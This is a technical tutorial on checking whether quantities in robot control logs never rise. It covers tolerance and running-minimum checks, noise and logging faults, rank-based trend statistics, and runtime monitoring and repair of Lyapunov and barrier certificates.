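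Two requirements can be permanently violated in combination before either is permanently violated by itself. Suppose the distance must never rise and the robot must also stop for an inspection at a distance between 4.5 and 5.5. After readings of 10, 8, 6 and 4, the distance has not risen, and the robot could still back up to 5 for its inspection, but doing so would raise the distance. To detect this, a monitor has to account for every possible continuation of the trace. With arithmetic comparisons of this kind, no algorithm can always determine the right verdict, although Winkler and colleagues identify restricted classes of formulas for which their method works.

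A formula may also hold only because its condition is never met, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. For example, "Whenever docking mode is on, the distance does not rise" is true of every run in which docking mode never comes on. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) is about auditing vacuous satisfaction in reinforcement learning guided by temporal logic. A simple precaution is to log how many steps the monitor compared, which shows whether a clean result rests on 500 comparisons or none.

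### The step check

"Never rises" by itself needs none of this reasoning about the future. The monitor only has to remember the previous reading:

```
previous = first reading
for each later reading:
    if reading > previous: raise an alarm
    previous = reading
```

The memory required does not grow with the length of the run. Progression, which *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* uses to evaluate formulas on reinforcement-learning episodes, helps show why. After each step, progression rewrites the formula into the part that the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. After the readings 10 and 9, that part is "the next reading is at most 9, and the quantity never rises after that". If the next reading is 8, the 9 is replaced by 8 and the rest of the formula stays the same.

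Comparing each reading with the one before it is enough. If the second reading is no higher than the first, and the third no higher than the second, then the third is no higher than the first, and so on along the trace. The ten docking readings form 45 pairs, but if all nine comparisons between neighbours hold, no reading is higher than any earlier one.

### Tolerance and the running minimum

On the docking trace, the step check raises three alarms, two of them for rises of 0.2 or less. Adding a tolerance, so that the alarm condition becomes reading > previous + 0.3, removes those two and leaves only the alarm for the rise from 5 to 5.5.

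The chain argument no longer works. If each reading may be up to 0.3 higher than the last, the third may be up to 0.6 higher than the first, and the allowance grows with every step. Suppose the docking robot has reached a distance of 4 and then drifts away by 0.2 per step. After 50 steps it is at 14, farther away than when it started, and the step check has not raised an alarm.

The repair is to compare each reading with the lowest reading so far, known as the running minimum:

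```
lowest = first reading
for each later reading:
    if reading > lowest + tolerance: raise an alarm
    lowest = the smaller of lowest and reading
```

This version also stores only one number, apart from the fixed tolerance. When the distance drifts up from 4, the lowest reading stays at 4. The distance first rises to 4.2, which is within the tolerance, and then to 4.4, which triggers the alarm.

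The next table shows both checks on the docking trace with a tolerance of 0.3.

| Reading | Change from previous reading | Lowest earlier reading | Difference from lowest | Step check | Running-minimum check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 9 | −1.0 | 10 | −1.0 | pass | pass |
| 9.2 | +0.2 | 9 | +0.2 | pass | pass |
| 8 | −1.2 | 9 | −1.0 | pass | pass |
| 7 | −1.0 | 8 | −1.0 | pass | pass |
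| 7.1 | +0.1 | 7 | +0.1 | pass | pass |
| 6 | −1.1 | 7 | −1.0 | pass | pass |
| 5 | −1.0 | 6 | −1.0 | pass | pass |
| 5.5 | +0.5 | 5 | +0.5 | alarm | alarm |
| 4 | −1.5 | 5 | −1.0 | pass | pass |

The two checks agree here because the robot makes up for each rise at the next step. If it had gone from 5 to 5.2 and then to 5.4, only the running-minimum check would have raised an alarm.

The running-minimum check is also less sensitive to how often the robot logs its position. If the robot took ten times as many readings, the rise from 5 to 5.5 could appear as ten rises of 0.05. The step check would pass all of them, but the running-minimum check would still raise an alarm once the distance exceeded 5.3.

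The tolerance can come from the sensor's specification. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) splits measurement error into an unknown constant offset and a random part that varies between readings. Suppose the random part stays within ±0.15. The offset cancels when the monitor compares two readings, but the random errors can add up to an apparent rise of 0.3. With a tolerance of 0.3, therefore, neither check can raise a false alarm.

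With the same tolerance, the running-minimum check also finds every violation that can be proved from the readings. If it raises no alarm, some path that never rises fits the data. One such path is, at each moment, the highest reading from then on minus 0.15. This path cannot rise, and it stays within 0.15 of every reading. The step check can miss provable violations, as in the example with 50 rises, where sensor error could explain any one rise but not all of them together.

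Finkbeiner and colleagues describe a similar gap for a warehouse robot. Their online monitor tests each moment separately and finds no violation. Their offline method searches for a single set of errors that would explain the whole trace and finds none, because one reading requires the constant offset to be positive and a later reading contradicts this. The offline method needs a general-purpose constraint solver, whereas checking "never rises" with bounded errors needs only the running minimum. If the errors have no firm bound, a statistical measure such as rank correlation may be better.

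A single false low reading can make the running-minimum check raise alarms on many later readings. Suppose a sensor glitch changes the docking robot's fourth reading from 8 to 2. All six later readings are above 2.3, so each one triggers an alarm. The step check would raise only two alarms, one when the readings return from 2 to 7 and one when they rise from 5 to 5.5. The monitor also has to reset the minimum when the robot backs away on purpose, for example after an operator cancels the docking.

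### Faults in the record

Both checks assume that the record contains the right readings in the right order. Finkbeiner and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some properties cannot be monitored at all when the connection to the monitor alters, delays or loses data. Such faults can make a check of "never rises" raise false alarms or miss real rises.

*Rises between samples* do not appear in the record. If the docking robot had logged only every second reading, starting with the first, the record would be 10, 9.2, 7, 6, 5.5. Starting with the second, it would be 9, 8, 7.1, 5, 4. Neither record contains a rise, although the full trace has three. A speed limit bounds how large a missed rise could be. If a robot moves at most 0.5 m/s and logs its distance every 2 seconds, then between readings of 5.0 m and 4.8 m it could have retreated to 5.4 m, but no farther.

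*Missing readings* can also hide a rise, but they cannot create one, since removing readings from a never-rising record leaves a never-rising record. However, the logging software can cause a false alarm when it fills the gap. If it inserts a zero, the next real reading looks like a large rise, and the running minimum stays at zero for the rest of the run. If it repeats the last reading, the "non-increasing" check is unaffected but the "strictly decreasing" check fails. SB-TemPsy fills gaps by interpolation and lets the user choose the method. Linear interpolation between two falling readings adds no rise, but cubic interpolation can overshoot and add one that never happened.

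When records are unevenly spaced in time, a minimum fall per step implies a faster minimum rate across shorter gaps. A short sample in *Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties* has gaps of 0.2 to 1.9 seconds between records, so the required rate would be almost ten times as high in the shortest gap as in the longest. It is better to divide each fall by the elapsed time and require a minimum rate.

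*Reordered readings* can create a false rise or hide a real one. If a steady approach of 10, 9, 8, 7 arrives as 10, 8, 9, 7, the monitor reports a rise of 1 that did not occur. If the docking robot's second and third readings are swapped, the record begins 10, 9.2, 9, 8, and the real rise from 9 to 9.2 disappears. If the sensor assigns the timestamps, they should be strictly increasing, so the monitor can detect reordering by checking them with the same one-number algorithm. An offline monitor can then sort the readings. An online monitor has to hold them back briefly in case an earlier one is still on its way, which delays any alarm. Timestamps that the logging software assigns on arrival are always in order, so the monitor can't use them to detect reordering.

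*Episode resets* look like jumps. Training and testing software often starts a new run as soon as the last one ends and writes both to the same file. A log of 5.5, 4, 10, 9 may contain the end of one docking attempt and the start of the next. The step check reports a rise of 6. The running-minimum check keeps raising alarms until the logged value falls to 4 plus the tolerance, which may never happen.

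Logging an episode number with every reading and clearing the stored value whenever the number changes would prevent these alarms. This is safer than ignoring all large jumps, which would also hide real faults, such as a robot suddenly losing track of its position. RTLola could handle the reset, because it can start a separate copy of a calculation for each new identifier and close that copy when it is no longer needed.

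## Measuring rise and fall when the record is noisy

A robot can approach its dock perfectly and still leave a record full of rises. Suppose the true distance falls by d at every step, and each reading carries an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The change between two neighbouring readings contains both errors, so its standard deviation is √2 × s, and the reading rises with probability

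Φ(−d / (√2 × s)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With d = 1 and s = 0.5, about 8% of steps go the wrong way. If the same robot logs its distance ten times as often, d shrinks to 0.1 while the noise stays the same, and the share rises to 44%. Over 90 steps that means about 40 rises in a run without a single real one. A robot that was not moving at all would produce about 45.

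Normally distributed errors have no bound, so in a long enough run some error will exceed any fixed tolerance. The alternative is to replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number that measures how far a trace is from falling throughout.

### Six measures on the docking trace

The simplest measure is the *share of wrong-way steps*, which is 3 of 9 on the docking trace (10, 9, 9.2, 8, 7, 7.1, 6, 5, 5.5, 4). It ignores the size of each rise, and on a fast, noisy log it barely distinguishes an approaching robot from a hovering one. In the example above, the expected count is 40 for the approaching robot and 45 for the hovering one, and chance alone moves the count by about 3 either way.

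The *largest rise above the running minimum*, which the running-minimum check compares with its tolerance, is 0.5. This measure reflects the size of a rise, but a single bad reading can distort it, as it can the check's result.

*Kendall's tau* compares every reading with every later one:

tau = (rising pairs − falling pairs) / (all pairs).

Tau is −1 if the quantity always falls, 1 if it always rises, and close to 0 if the order looks random. The docking trace has 3 rising and 42 falling pairs, so tau is −39/45, or −0.87. Noise has little effect on tau because most pairs are far enough apart in time that the true movement is much larger than the errors. In the fast-logging example, where 44% of steps go the wrong way, tau still averages about −0.89. For the hovering robot, tau would average 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

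*Spearman's rho* gives each reading two ranks, one by time and one by size, and computes the correlation between them. Without ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1)).

For the docking trace, the sum is 324, which gives a rho of −0.96. Rho is closer to −1 than tau is because each of the three rises swaps two readings with neighbouring ranks, and squaring gives such small displacements little weight. Robotics researchers apply the same idea to learned progress estimates and call it value-order correlation.

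Neither rank measure reflects how large a rise is. The traces 10, 4, 9, 3 and 10, 4, 4.1, 3 have the same tau and rho, although the first rises by 5 and the second by 0.1.

*Deletion distance* is the smallest number of readings whose removal leaves a sequence that never rises. It is 3 here, one for each rise. *Edit Distance to Monotonicity in Sliding Windows* (Chan, Lam and colleagues, 2011) computes it as the length of the sequence minus the length of its longest correctly ordered subsequence. A wild reading adds only one deletion, however far off it is, so a sensor glitch barely raises the distance, but neither does a brief real retreat. Computing the distance exactly on a live stream takes memory that grows with the length of the stream. *Space efficient streaming algorithms for the distance to monotonicity* (Saks and Seshadhri, 2012) gives an algorithm that comes within a chosen percentage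 of the true value, using memory that grows only with the square of the logarithm of the length. For a docking run of a few thousand readings, an offline program can compute the exact answer.

*Isotonic regression* finds the curve that best fits the readings without ever rising, and the remaining error measures how far the trace is from such a curve. The usual method is pool-adjacent-violators, which *Adaptive Monotone Shrinkage for Regression* (2015) describes. It moves along the trace until a reading is higher than the one before, replaces both with their average, and then checks backwards in case the average is now higher than an earlier value. On the docking trace it merges 9 and 9.2 into 9.1, 7 and 7.1 into 7.05, and 5 and 5.5 into 5.25. The squared errors add up to 0.15, of which the last pair contributes 0.125.

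Lemire, Brooks and Yan (2007), in *An Optimal Linear Time Algorithm for Quasi-Monotonic Segmentation*, give a falling curve that minimises the largest single error instead of the sum of squares. At each moment, its value is the average of the running minimum (the lowest reading so far) and the highest reading from then on. Its largest error is half the largest rise above the running minimum, or 0.25 for the docking trace.

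### Late reversals and sliding windows

Suppose a robot takes 100 distance readings. The distance falls by 1 at each step from 100 to 11, then rises over the last ten readings from 11.5 to 20.5, again in steps of 1. Only 100 of the 4,950 pairs rise, so tau is −0.96. By this measure the run looks better than the docking trace, even though the robot was backing away at the end.

Computing the measure over a sliding window of only the most recent readings fixes this. With a window of ten, tau turns positive at the fifth rising reading and reaches 1 at the ninth. Chan and colleagues study windows for a similar reason. Packets that arrive out of order can indicate network congestion, but because traffic comes in bursts, recent packets reflect the network's present state better than the whole history does.

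Shorter windows react faster but raise more false alarms. If a robot hovers and its readings have independent errors, a window of ten readings has less than a 1% chance of reaching a tau of 0.6, while a window of five has a 12% chance. A 100-reading run contains 96 overlapping windows of five, so on average about 11 of them would reach 0.6 by chance.

Khismatullina and Vogt (2019), in *Multiscale Inference and Long-Run Variance Estimation in Nonparametric Regression*, handle this for a completed record by testing windows of many sizes together. For each window they divide an estimate of the slope by the noise level, then subtract a penalty from its absolute value:

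√(2 × ln(1 / share of the record that the window covers)).

The penalty is 1.2 for a window covering half the record and 3.0 for one covering a hundredth of it. Without the penalty, the smallest windows would dominate, because there are so many of them and the most extreme of many chance results tends to be large. For long records, the method keeps the chance of any false finding across all windows at a chosen level, such as 5%. A live monitor that repeats its test after every reading needs a sequential test instead.

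A window can also show a different trend from the whole record when both are correct. *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend* (Romano and Tirlea, 2024) constructs a sequence that almost always rises from one step to the next but falls in the long run because of rare, very large drops. A robot that drifts away by 0.1 per step for 99 steps and then corrects by 20 behaves like this. The paper therefore defines a local version of Kendall's statistic, which compares each reading only with the next few. The engineer has to decide which of the two trends matters for the task.

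### The Mann–Kendall test

How far from zero must tau be before it counts as evidence of a trend? The Mann–Kendall test answers with S, the number of rising pairs minus the number of falling pairs, which is −39 for the docking trace. If the readings were independent draws from one distribution, every order would be equally likely. S would then average zero, with a variance (when there are no ties) of

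n × (n − 1) × (2n + 5) / 18.

For ten readings the variance is 125. *The influence of autocorrelation on the ability to detect trend* (Yue, Pilon and colleagues, 2002) gives the standardised value for a negative S as (S + 1) / √variance, which is −3.40 here. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a value that low is about 1 in 3,000.

The normal approximation is too rough for ten or fewer readings, and Collaud Coen, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the prewhitening method, the time granularity, and the time segmentation*, call for the exact distribution. Of the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten readings, 209 have three or fewer rising pairs, so the exact distribution gives a probability of about 1 in 17,000 for a count that low.

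Both figures assume independent readings, but readings in control logs are rarely independent. If air currents have pushed a hovering robot slightly too far out, it will probably still be too far out a tenth of a second later. This slow wandering in its distance looks like a trend. Yue and colleagues show by simulation that positive correlation between successive readings leaves the average of S at zero but widens its spread. The ordinary p-value is based on the narrower spread, so it is too small.

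Romano and Tirlea simulated series without a trend and applied a one-sided test that should find a rising trend in only 5% of them. When the correlation between neighbouring readings was 0.6, the test found one in 18% to 21% of the series. The rate was about the same for series of 10 readings as for series of 1,000.

Faster logging increases the error rate. A process whose correlation is 0.6 between readings one second apart can have a correlation of 0.95 between readings a tenth of a second apart. Romano and Tirlea's variance formula implies that on a long record with that higher correlation, the same test would be wrong about 39% of the time. The test uses ten times as many readings, but they contain little new information. A monitor that relies on the test could wrongly report that a hovering robot is retreating or that it is making progress.

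There are several standard corrections:

- *Variance correction* multiplies the variance of S by a factor estimated from the correlations. A correlation of 0.6 makes the variance about four times as large in a long record. With that factor, the docking robot's −3.40 would become −1.70, which a two-sided test at the 5% level does not count as a trend.
- *Prewhitening* subtracts from each reading r times the previous one, where r is the correlation between neighbours. This also shrinks any real trend. With r = 0.6, a steady fall of 1 per step becomes a fall of 0.4.
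- *Trend-free prewhitening*, which Yue and colleagues propose, first estimates the slope as the median slope over all pairs (−0.67 per step for the docking trace). It subtracts that trend, prewhitens what is left, adds the trend back and then runs the test.
- *Averaging* neighbouring readings into blocks lowers the correlation, though not always enough. It leaves fewer data and delays any alarm.
- *Block bootstrapping* estimates the spread of S by resampling whole stretches of consecutive readings, so that the dependence within each stretch survives.

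None of these methods is best in every case. *Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ* (2020) proposes variance correction for early-warning signals when data are limited, but Yue and colleagues found that the correction still produced far too many false trends in series of 20 and 50 readings. According to Collaud Coen and colleagues, plain prewhitening gives few false trends but misses real ones, while the trend-free version detects real trends better but gives more false ones. They combine the two by accepting a trend only if both detect it.

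Romano and Tirlea divide S by an estimate of its spread that allows for correlation, then compare the result with the values from randomly shuffled copies of the record. At a correlation of 0.6, the error rate stayed between 3.5% and 6.8%. The error rate was 19% with 50 readings and a correlation of −0.6, which might arise if a controller overcorrects at every step. The R package *modifiedmk* includes versions of most of the corrections in the list.

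Many of these methods come from hydrology and climate science, where researchers cannot rerun the process they measured. A robotics engineer can set the alarm threshold more directly by recording the robot many times while it holds its position, computing S over windows of the intended length, and using the observed spread of S.

### Splitting a trace by direction

A single score cannot show where a run changed direction. *Quasi-monotonic segmentation of state variable behavior for reactive control* (Fitzgerald, Lemire and Brooks) splits a record into rising and falling segments, ignoring movements smaller than a chosen scale. During a falling segment, the algorithm stores the lowest reading. When a later reading is higher by at least the chosen scale, the algorithm ends the falling segment at that lowest reading and starts a rising one. It then tracks the highest reading instead. In effect,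 this is the running-minimum check, restarted in the opposite direction after each alarm. It can run live, and the time per reading does not grow with the length of the run.

At a scale of 0.3, the docking trace splits into a fall from 10 to 5, a rise to 5.5 and a fall to 4, but at a scale of 1 it is a single fall. On data from a life-support system, where a tank repeatedly filled and was pumped out, a scale of 1 gave six segments. Five matched the filling and emptying, and the other ended at a sudden drop, probably when somebody picked up the tank.

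To help choose a scale, Lemire and colleagues plot the largest remaining error against the number of segments. For the docking trace, the error is 0.25 with one segment, 0.1 with three, 0.05 with five and zero with seven. On a heartbeat recording with 14 beats and about five clear movements per beat, the curve levelled off between 50 and 70 segments, close to the expected 70. On a random walk, the curve fell smoothly, so no scale stood out.

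The method has two weaknesses that matter for control. It records direction but not speed, so a robot whose approach has slowed almost to a stop stays in the same falling segment. A single bad reading larger than the scale also creates a false segment, although its short length often makes it recognizable.

### Which measure for which failure

The table compares the docking trace with three variations:

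- *Glitch*: the docking trace with its fourth reading changed from 8 to 2.
- *Reversal*: 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5.
- *Stall*: 10, 9, 8, followed by seven readings of 7.

| Measure | Docking | Glitch | Reversal | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-way steps | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Largest rise above running minimum | 0.5 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | −0.87 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.53 |
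| Spearman's rho | −0.96 | −0.71 | −0.73 | −0.81 |
| Deletion distance | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Squared error of best falling curve | 0.15 | 17.45 | 3.70 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau, last five readings | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.6 | 0 |

The largest rise above the running minimum is the natural choice for detecting a sudden retreat, as long as something else filters out glitches. Deletion distance can do that, because in the glitch column it increases by only 1 while the largest rise increases tenfold. If deleting only one or two points would remove a large rise, the rise is probably a sensor fault, or at least a very short retreat.

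Whole-run measures can easily miss a lasting reversal. The reversal has the same share of wrong-way steps and the same deletion distance as the successful docking, and the same tau as the glitch. Tau over a recent window separates the reversal, the glitch and the docking from the stall, but it can't separate the glitch from the docking because their last five readings are identical. The window should be as long as the acceptable delay allows, since noise can easily distort tau over only five readings.

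Four of the measures give the stalled robot a perfect score, because standing still never breaks a "non-increasing" requirement. A windowed tau near zero reveals the stall, and so does requiring a minimum fall over the window. A long window and a Mann–Kendall test with one of the corrections suit slow drift hidden by noise better than any count of single steps. Segmentation suits a robot that swings back and forth around its dock, because the sizes of successive segments show whether the swings are shrinking or growing.

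## Checking stability and safety functions when the system is deterministic

A system is deterministic if the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. In such a system, a certificate of stability or safety must meet its condition at every step. If the readings are accurate, a single violation shows that the certificate is wrong for the system as it now behaves. With random disturbances, the condition may hold only on average, so a monitor needs a statistical test like the one in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026).

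### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V is a certificate of stability. Aleksandr Lyapunov published the method in 1892, and Ahmadi and Parrilo (2008), in *Non-monotonic Lyapunov functions for stability of discrete time nonlinear and switched systems*, use a version for systems that move in steps. V must be continuous and meet four conditions:

- V is zero at the target.
- V is positive everywhere else.
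- V grows without limit as the state moves away from the target.
- V(next) < V(now) from every state except the target.

If all four hold, every run converges to the target, and a run that starts close enough to the target stays close.

A run stays close to the target because V never rises. If it starts where V is at most 2, it can never enter a region where V is above 2. A smaller starting value confines the run more tightly around the target.

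Convergence is less obvious, because a quantity can fall forever without approaching zero. Suppose V started at 7 and levelled off at 6. The run would then stay in the bounded region where V is between 6 and 7, which excludes the target, and V falls from every state there. If the system's equations are continuous, V falls by at least some fixed amount at each step in that region, say 0.01. After a little over 100 steps V would be below 6, which contradicts the assumption. V therefore has to approach zero. This argument is valid only if V falls from every state in the region, including those that no recorded run has visited.

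As an example, let x be a robot's sideways offset from the centre line of its approach. The offset grows by 10% per step unless the controller pushes back:

x(next) = 1.1x + u, with u = −0.3x.

Together these give x(next) = 0.8x. With V = x², V(next) is 0.64V, so V falls by 36% at every step. Suppose the thruster loses part of its force.

| Force lost | x(next) | Change in V per step | Never rises? | Falls by at least 20%? |
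|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8x | −36% | yes | yes |
| Half | 0.95x | −9.75% | yes | no |
| 80% | 1.04x | +8.16% | no | no |

With 80% of the force lost, the fault is detectable after one step, when V has risen from 100 to 108.16 and x has moved only from 10 to 10.4. With half the force lost, V still falls at every step, so a monitor that checks only for rises would never raise an alarm. But the robot needs 90 steps to bring the offset from 10 to below 0.1, compared with 21 for a healthy thruster. Requiring V to fall by at least 20% per step catches this fault at the first step. In general, the "never rises" check detects a loss of more than two thirds of the force, and the 20% check detects a loss of more than about 31%.

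A percentage requirement also needs an exception close to the target. Long and colleagues note that policies trained by reinforcement learning often settle near the target instead of exactly on it. They therefore exclude a small ball around the target when they train and test their certificates, and a monitor should do the same.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function certifies safety by assigning each state a margin h that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe several older methods that keep h from becoming negative by never letting it decrease. They call this stronger than necessary. Under this requirement, a robot whose margin is its distance to a wall could never move closer to the wall, even from 100 metres away.

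The modern condition limits how fast the margin may shrink. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives it for systems that move in steps:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

With γ = 0.3, the margin may lose up to 30% of its present value at each step. A robot 100 metres from the wall may move 30 metres closer in one step, but at 1 metre it may move only 0.3 metres closer. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) includes a one-line proof that this limit keeps the system safe. After n steps the margin is at least (1 − γ)ⁿ times its starting value, and that product is never negative.

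This check can disagree completely with a check for rises in distance. Suppose the docking robot must stay at least 3 away from the dock until an operator clears it to go in. Its margin is then the distance minus 3:

7, 6, 6.2, 5, 4, 4.1, 3, 2, 2.5, 1.

With γ = 0.3, two of the nine steps violate the condition. The margin falls from 3 to 2, below the minimum of 2.1, and later from 2.5 to 1, below the minimum of 1.75. In both steps the robot approaches the dock faster than the condition allows. The three steps at which the distance rises all pass, because moving away from the dock increases the margin. The robot never enters the forbidden zone, so a violation is a warning and does not by itself mean that anything unsafe has happened.

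Ames and colleagues point out that if noise or a modelling error pushes the system outside the safe set, a controller that keeps to the condition brings it back towards safety. For example, with h = −1 and γ = 0.3, the next margin must be at least −0.7, and the one after that at least −0.49.

Terminology varies, so an engineer has to read the certificate's definition before writing the monitor. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the sign, so that high values are dangerous, and describes the conventional certificate as one that must never increase. A plain monotonicity check is the right one for that kind of certificate.

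### Monitoring and repairing a learned certificate

Researchers often train a neural network as a certificate, together with the policy. As with learned ranking functions, the certificate can meet its conditions at the sampled states and still violate them elsewhere.

*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) uses monitors to find such errors in systems that can be run but whose equations are unknown. Monitoring the certificate has two advantages over monitoring the goal. First, it can reveal a problem before a collision, whereas a monitor that looks only for unsafe states reacts afterward. Second, a single rise in V refutes the certificate, but no finite record can refute the claim that a drone will eventually reach its destination.

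The first of their two monitors, CertPM, raises a warning at an observed state if the state is unsafe, the barrier function B is negative, or B is shrinking too fast. The paper calls the limit on shrinking the "non-decreasing condition", but it lets B shrink at a rate of up to B per second. If observations are 0.1 seconds apart, B may shrink by up to 10% between them. For a Lyapunov function V, CertPM checks that V is never negative, is zero at the goal, and falls everywhere else.

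The second monitor, PredPM, is designed to warn earlier. It estimates how soon the system could reach an unsafe state or break one of the barrier conditions, given a limit on its acceleration, and compares each estimate with a user-set threshold. In the paper's two plotted runs, one with a drone and one with a ship, the estimated time until B could become negative reached zero before the estimated time until the system could reach an unsafe state.

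To repair the networks, the method uses the monitor's warnings as training data. It starts many runs from random initial states and collects every state at which the monitor raises a warning. It sorts these states by the condition they relate to, then retrains the networks with a penalty for the amount by which each condition fails. The user can retrain both the policy and the certificate, or only the certificate.

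One test task is a parcel-delivery drone flying among 1,024 other drones. The table gives averages over 50 runs after repair.

| Version | Flagged states used | Time outside unsafe states | Time with B ≥ 0 | Time within B's shrink limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Retrained on unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| Repaired with CertPM | 548 | 99.13% | 100% | 90.66% |
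| Repaired with PredPM, most sensitive of three settings | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100% | 91.67% |

The safety figures measure the share of time spent in safe states, not how many deliveries succeeded. In a two-minute run, an increase from 93.99% to 99.13% cuts the time in unsafe states from about 7 seconds to about 1 second, and a collision could still occur in that second. The comparison with the second row is the best evidence that certificates help. CertPM supplied fewer training states than the simple monitor but produced a safer policy, presumably because many of its states came from before the danger rather than during it.

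In the first row, before repair, B broke its shrink limit about 55% of the time, while the drone was in an unsafe state only 6% of the time. The drone was therefore in a safe state for at least 89% of the time that B was breaking the limit. Some of these violations may have come just before a collision, but a warning from this certificate often meant that the certificate was wrong.

In the other task, a ship steers among 32 others. Its policy was already safe almost 100% of the time, so Yu and colleagues kept it fixed and repaired only the barrier function. Violations dropped substantially after a first round of 15,000 monitored runs and a second of 20,000. They also trained a Lyapunov function, V, for the drone. CertPM found 3,000 violations in 25,000 runs. After retraining, V decreased 91.32% of the time, up from 83.13%.

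A certificate that fails 9% of the time is still not a proof. Yu and colleagues say their method gives no guarantee for a repaired policy, which could in principle be worse than the original, although they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for policies that already have a safety rate of at least 90%.

### Verifying the region just ahead

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) propose a compromise between monitoring and full verification in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. While the system runs, their monitor verifies the certificate for all the states the system could reach in the near future.

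Checking only the region just ahead can require far fewer grid points than checking the whole state space. If a verifier needs 100 grid points along each dimension, a system with six state variables requires 100⁶ points, or a trillion, but a grid along a single path through the same space requires only about 100. The region just ahead is larger than a path but still far smaller than the whole space.

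At each step, the monitor computes a cone containing every state the system could reach within a chosen horizon. This computation requires only the system's equations and the limits on the control input, not the policy. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the check ends there. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the present state and the unsafe state for a point on the barrier's boundary, where B = 0.

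The method relies on the neural network being built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input. Such a network divides the state space into many pieces, and B is linear on each. Within one piece, the barrier condition becomes a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can check quickly. The monitor first checks the piece where it found the boundary, then moves outward to neighbouring pieces inside the cone. If the condition fails on any piece, the monitor raises a warning, which can trigger a switch to a fallback controller.

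The test case is a satellite that approaches another in orbit and has to stay within its line of sight. Henzinger and colleagues first tried to verify four certificates of different sizes over the whole state space:

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Full verification | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | safe | 50 seconds |
| 4 | 8 | safe | 253 seconds |
| 8 | 16 | no result | over 2 hours |
| 16 | 16 | unsafe | 6 seconds |

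They then monitored 323 runs from random starting states. The monitor raised no warnings for the two certificates that had passed, and it found violations in both of the others, including the one that full verification could not settle. The controller acts every 100 milliseconds, and the average overhead stayed below 16 milliseconds per step, even when the monitor looked 20 seconds ahead.

That average does not quite establish that the monitor is fast enough, because the monitor's guarantee requires every check, even the slowest, to finish before the next observation. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checking takes more work near the barrier's boundary, where the monitor has more pieces to verify and the fallback controller has the least time to react.

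The number of warnings also depends heavily on the horizon. For the largest certificate, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of the 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. The cone includes every manoeuvre that the thrusters allow, so with a longer horizon the monitor finds more errors in places that the satellite might never visit. As the paper notes, even an incorrect certificate may be good enough in part of the state space.

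### Why a clean record does not cover other states

Return to the robot with the sideways offset, and suppose its thruster works perfectly but cannot push harder than 1. The controller's command of −0.3x is then available only up to an offset of about 3.3. Beyond that, on the positive side,

x(next) = 1.1x − 1.

An offset of 9 shrinks to 8.9 and eventually to zero, while an offset of 10 stays at 10. An offset of 12 grows to 12.2, which raises V from 144 to 148.84, and the robot never comes back. V would never rise in a thousand runs started between −9 and 9, so their records would not reveal this failure.

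Testing random states is better than relying on ordinary runs because it can reach states the controller normally avoids, but it doesn't prove that every state passes. If 10,000 independent random states all pass, the share of failing states is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but a policy might still steer the system into one of them. Wooding and colleagues therefore send each trained certificate to a solver that searches the whole state space for a violation. Any violation it finds becomes a new training example, and the cycle repeats until the solver finds none or someone stops it.

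With extra knowledge about the system, a few observations can sometimes support conclusions about unobserved states. Wooding and colleagues build their model from a single recorded run, which works if the record is noise-free and varied enough, and if the engineer can list every kind of term that might appear in the system's equations.

It also helps to know that the system preserves order, meaning that a state that starts higher stays at least as high. Mathematicians call such systems monotone, although their states can rise and fall over time. For the robot with the limited thruster, a run that starts at 9 always stays above a run that starts at 5, so two runs from −9 and 9 are enough to bound every run that starts between them. These two runs don't show what happens when the robot starts at 12.

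*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses this property to certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. The method requires that any state above an unsafe one is also unsafe, as with congestion in a traffic network. It can then verify a whole region from a finite number of simulator queries at carefully chosen states. The method assumes that the system preserves order, so the engineer has to know this from the physics or the design.

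### Allowing brief rises

A rise in V can also be harmless. Ahmadi and Parrilo give an example with a single variable x that changes by a different factor depending on its size:

- if |x| is 9 or more, x is multiplied by 0.4
- from 7 up to 9, by 0.75
- from 6 up to 7, by 1.5
- below 6, by 0.5

Every run goes to zero, but one that starts at 21 passes through 8.4, 6.3, 9.45, 3.78 and 1.89. With V = |x|, the move from 6.3 to 9.45 is a 50% rise. A monitor that checked V for rises would raise an alarm on a stable system.

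Lyapunov's method still applies here, but it requires a more complicated function. Ahmadi and Parrilo keep the simple function and relax the condition instead. For some fixed weight τ that is zero or positive, they require

τ × (V two steps ahead − V now) + (V one step ahead − V now) < 0.

At least one of the two differences must be negative, so V must be below its present value after one step or after two. Repeating this argument gives a decreasing sequence of values, at most two steps apart, that converges to zero. The condition also limits how high V can rise between those values.

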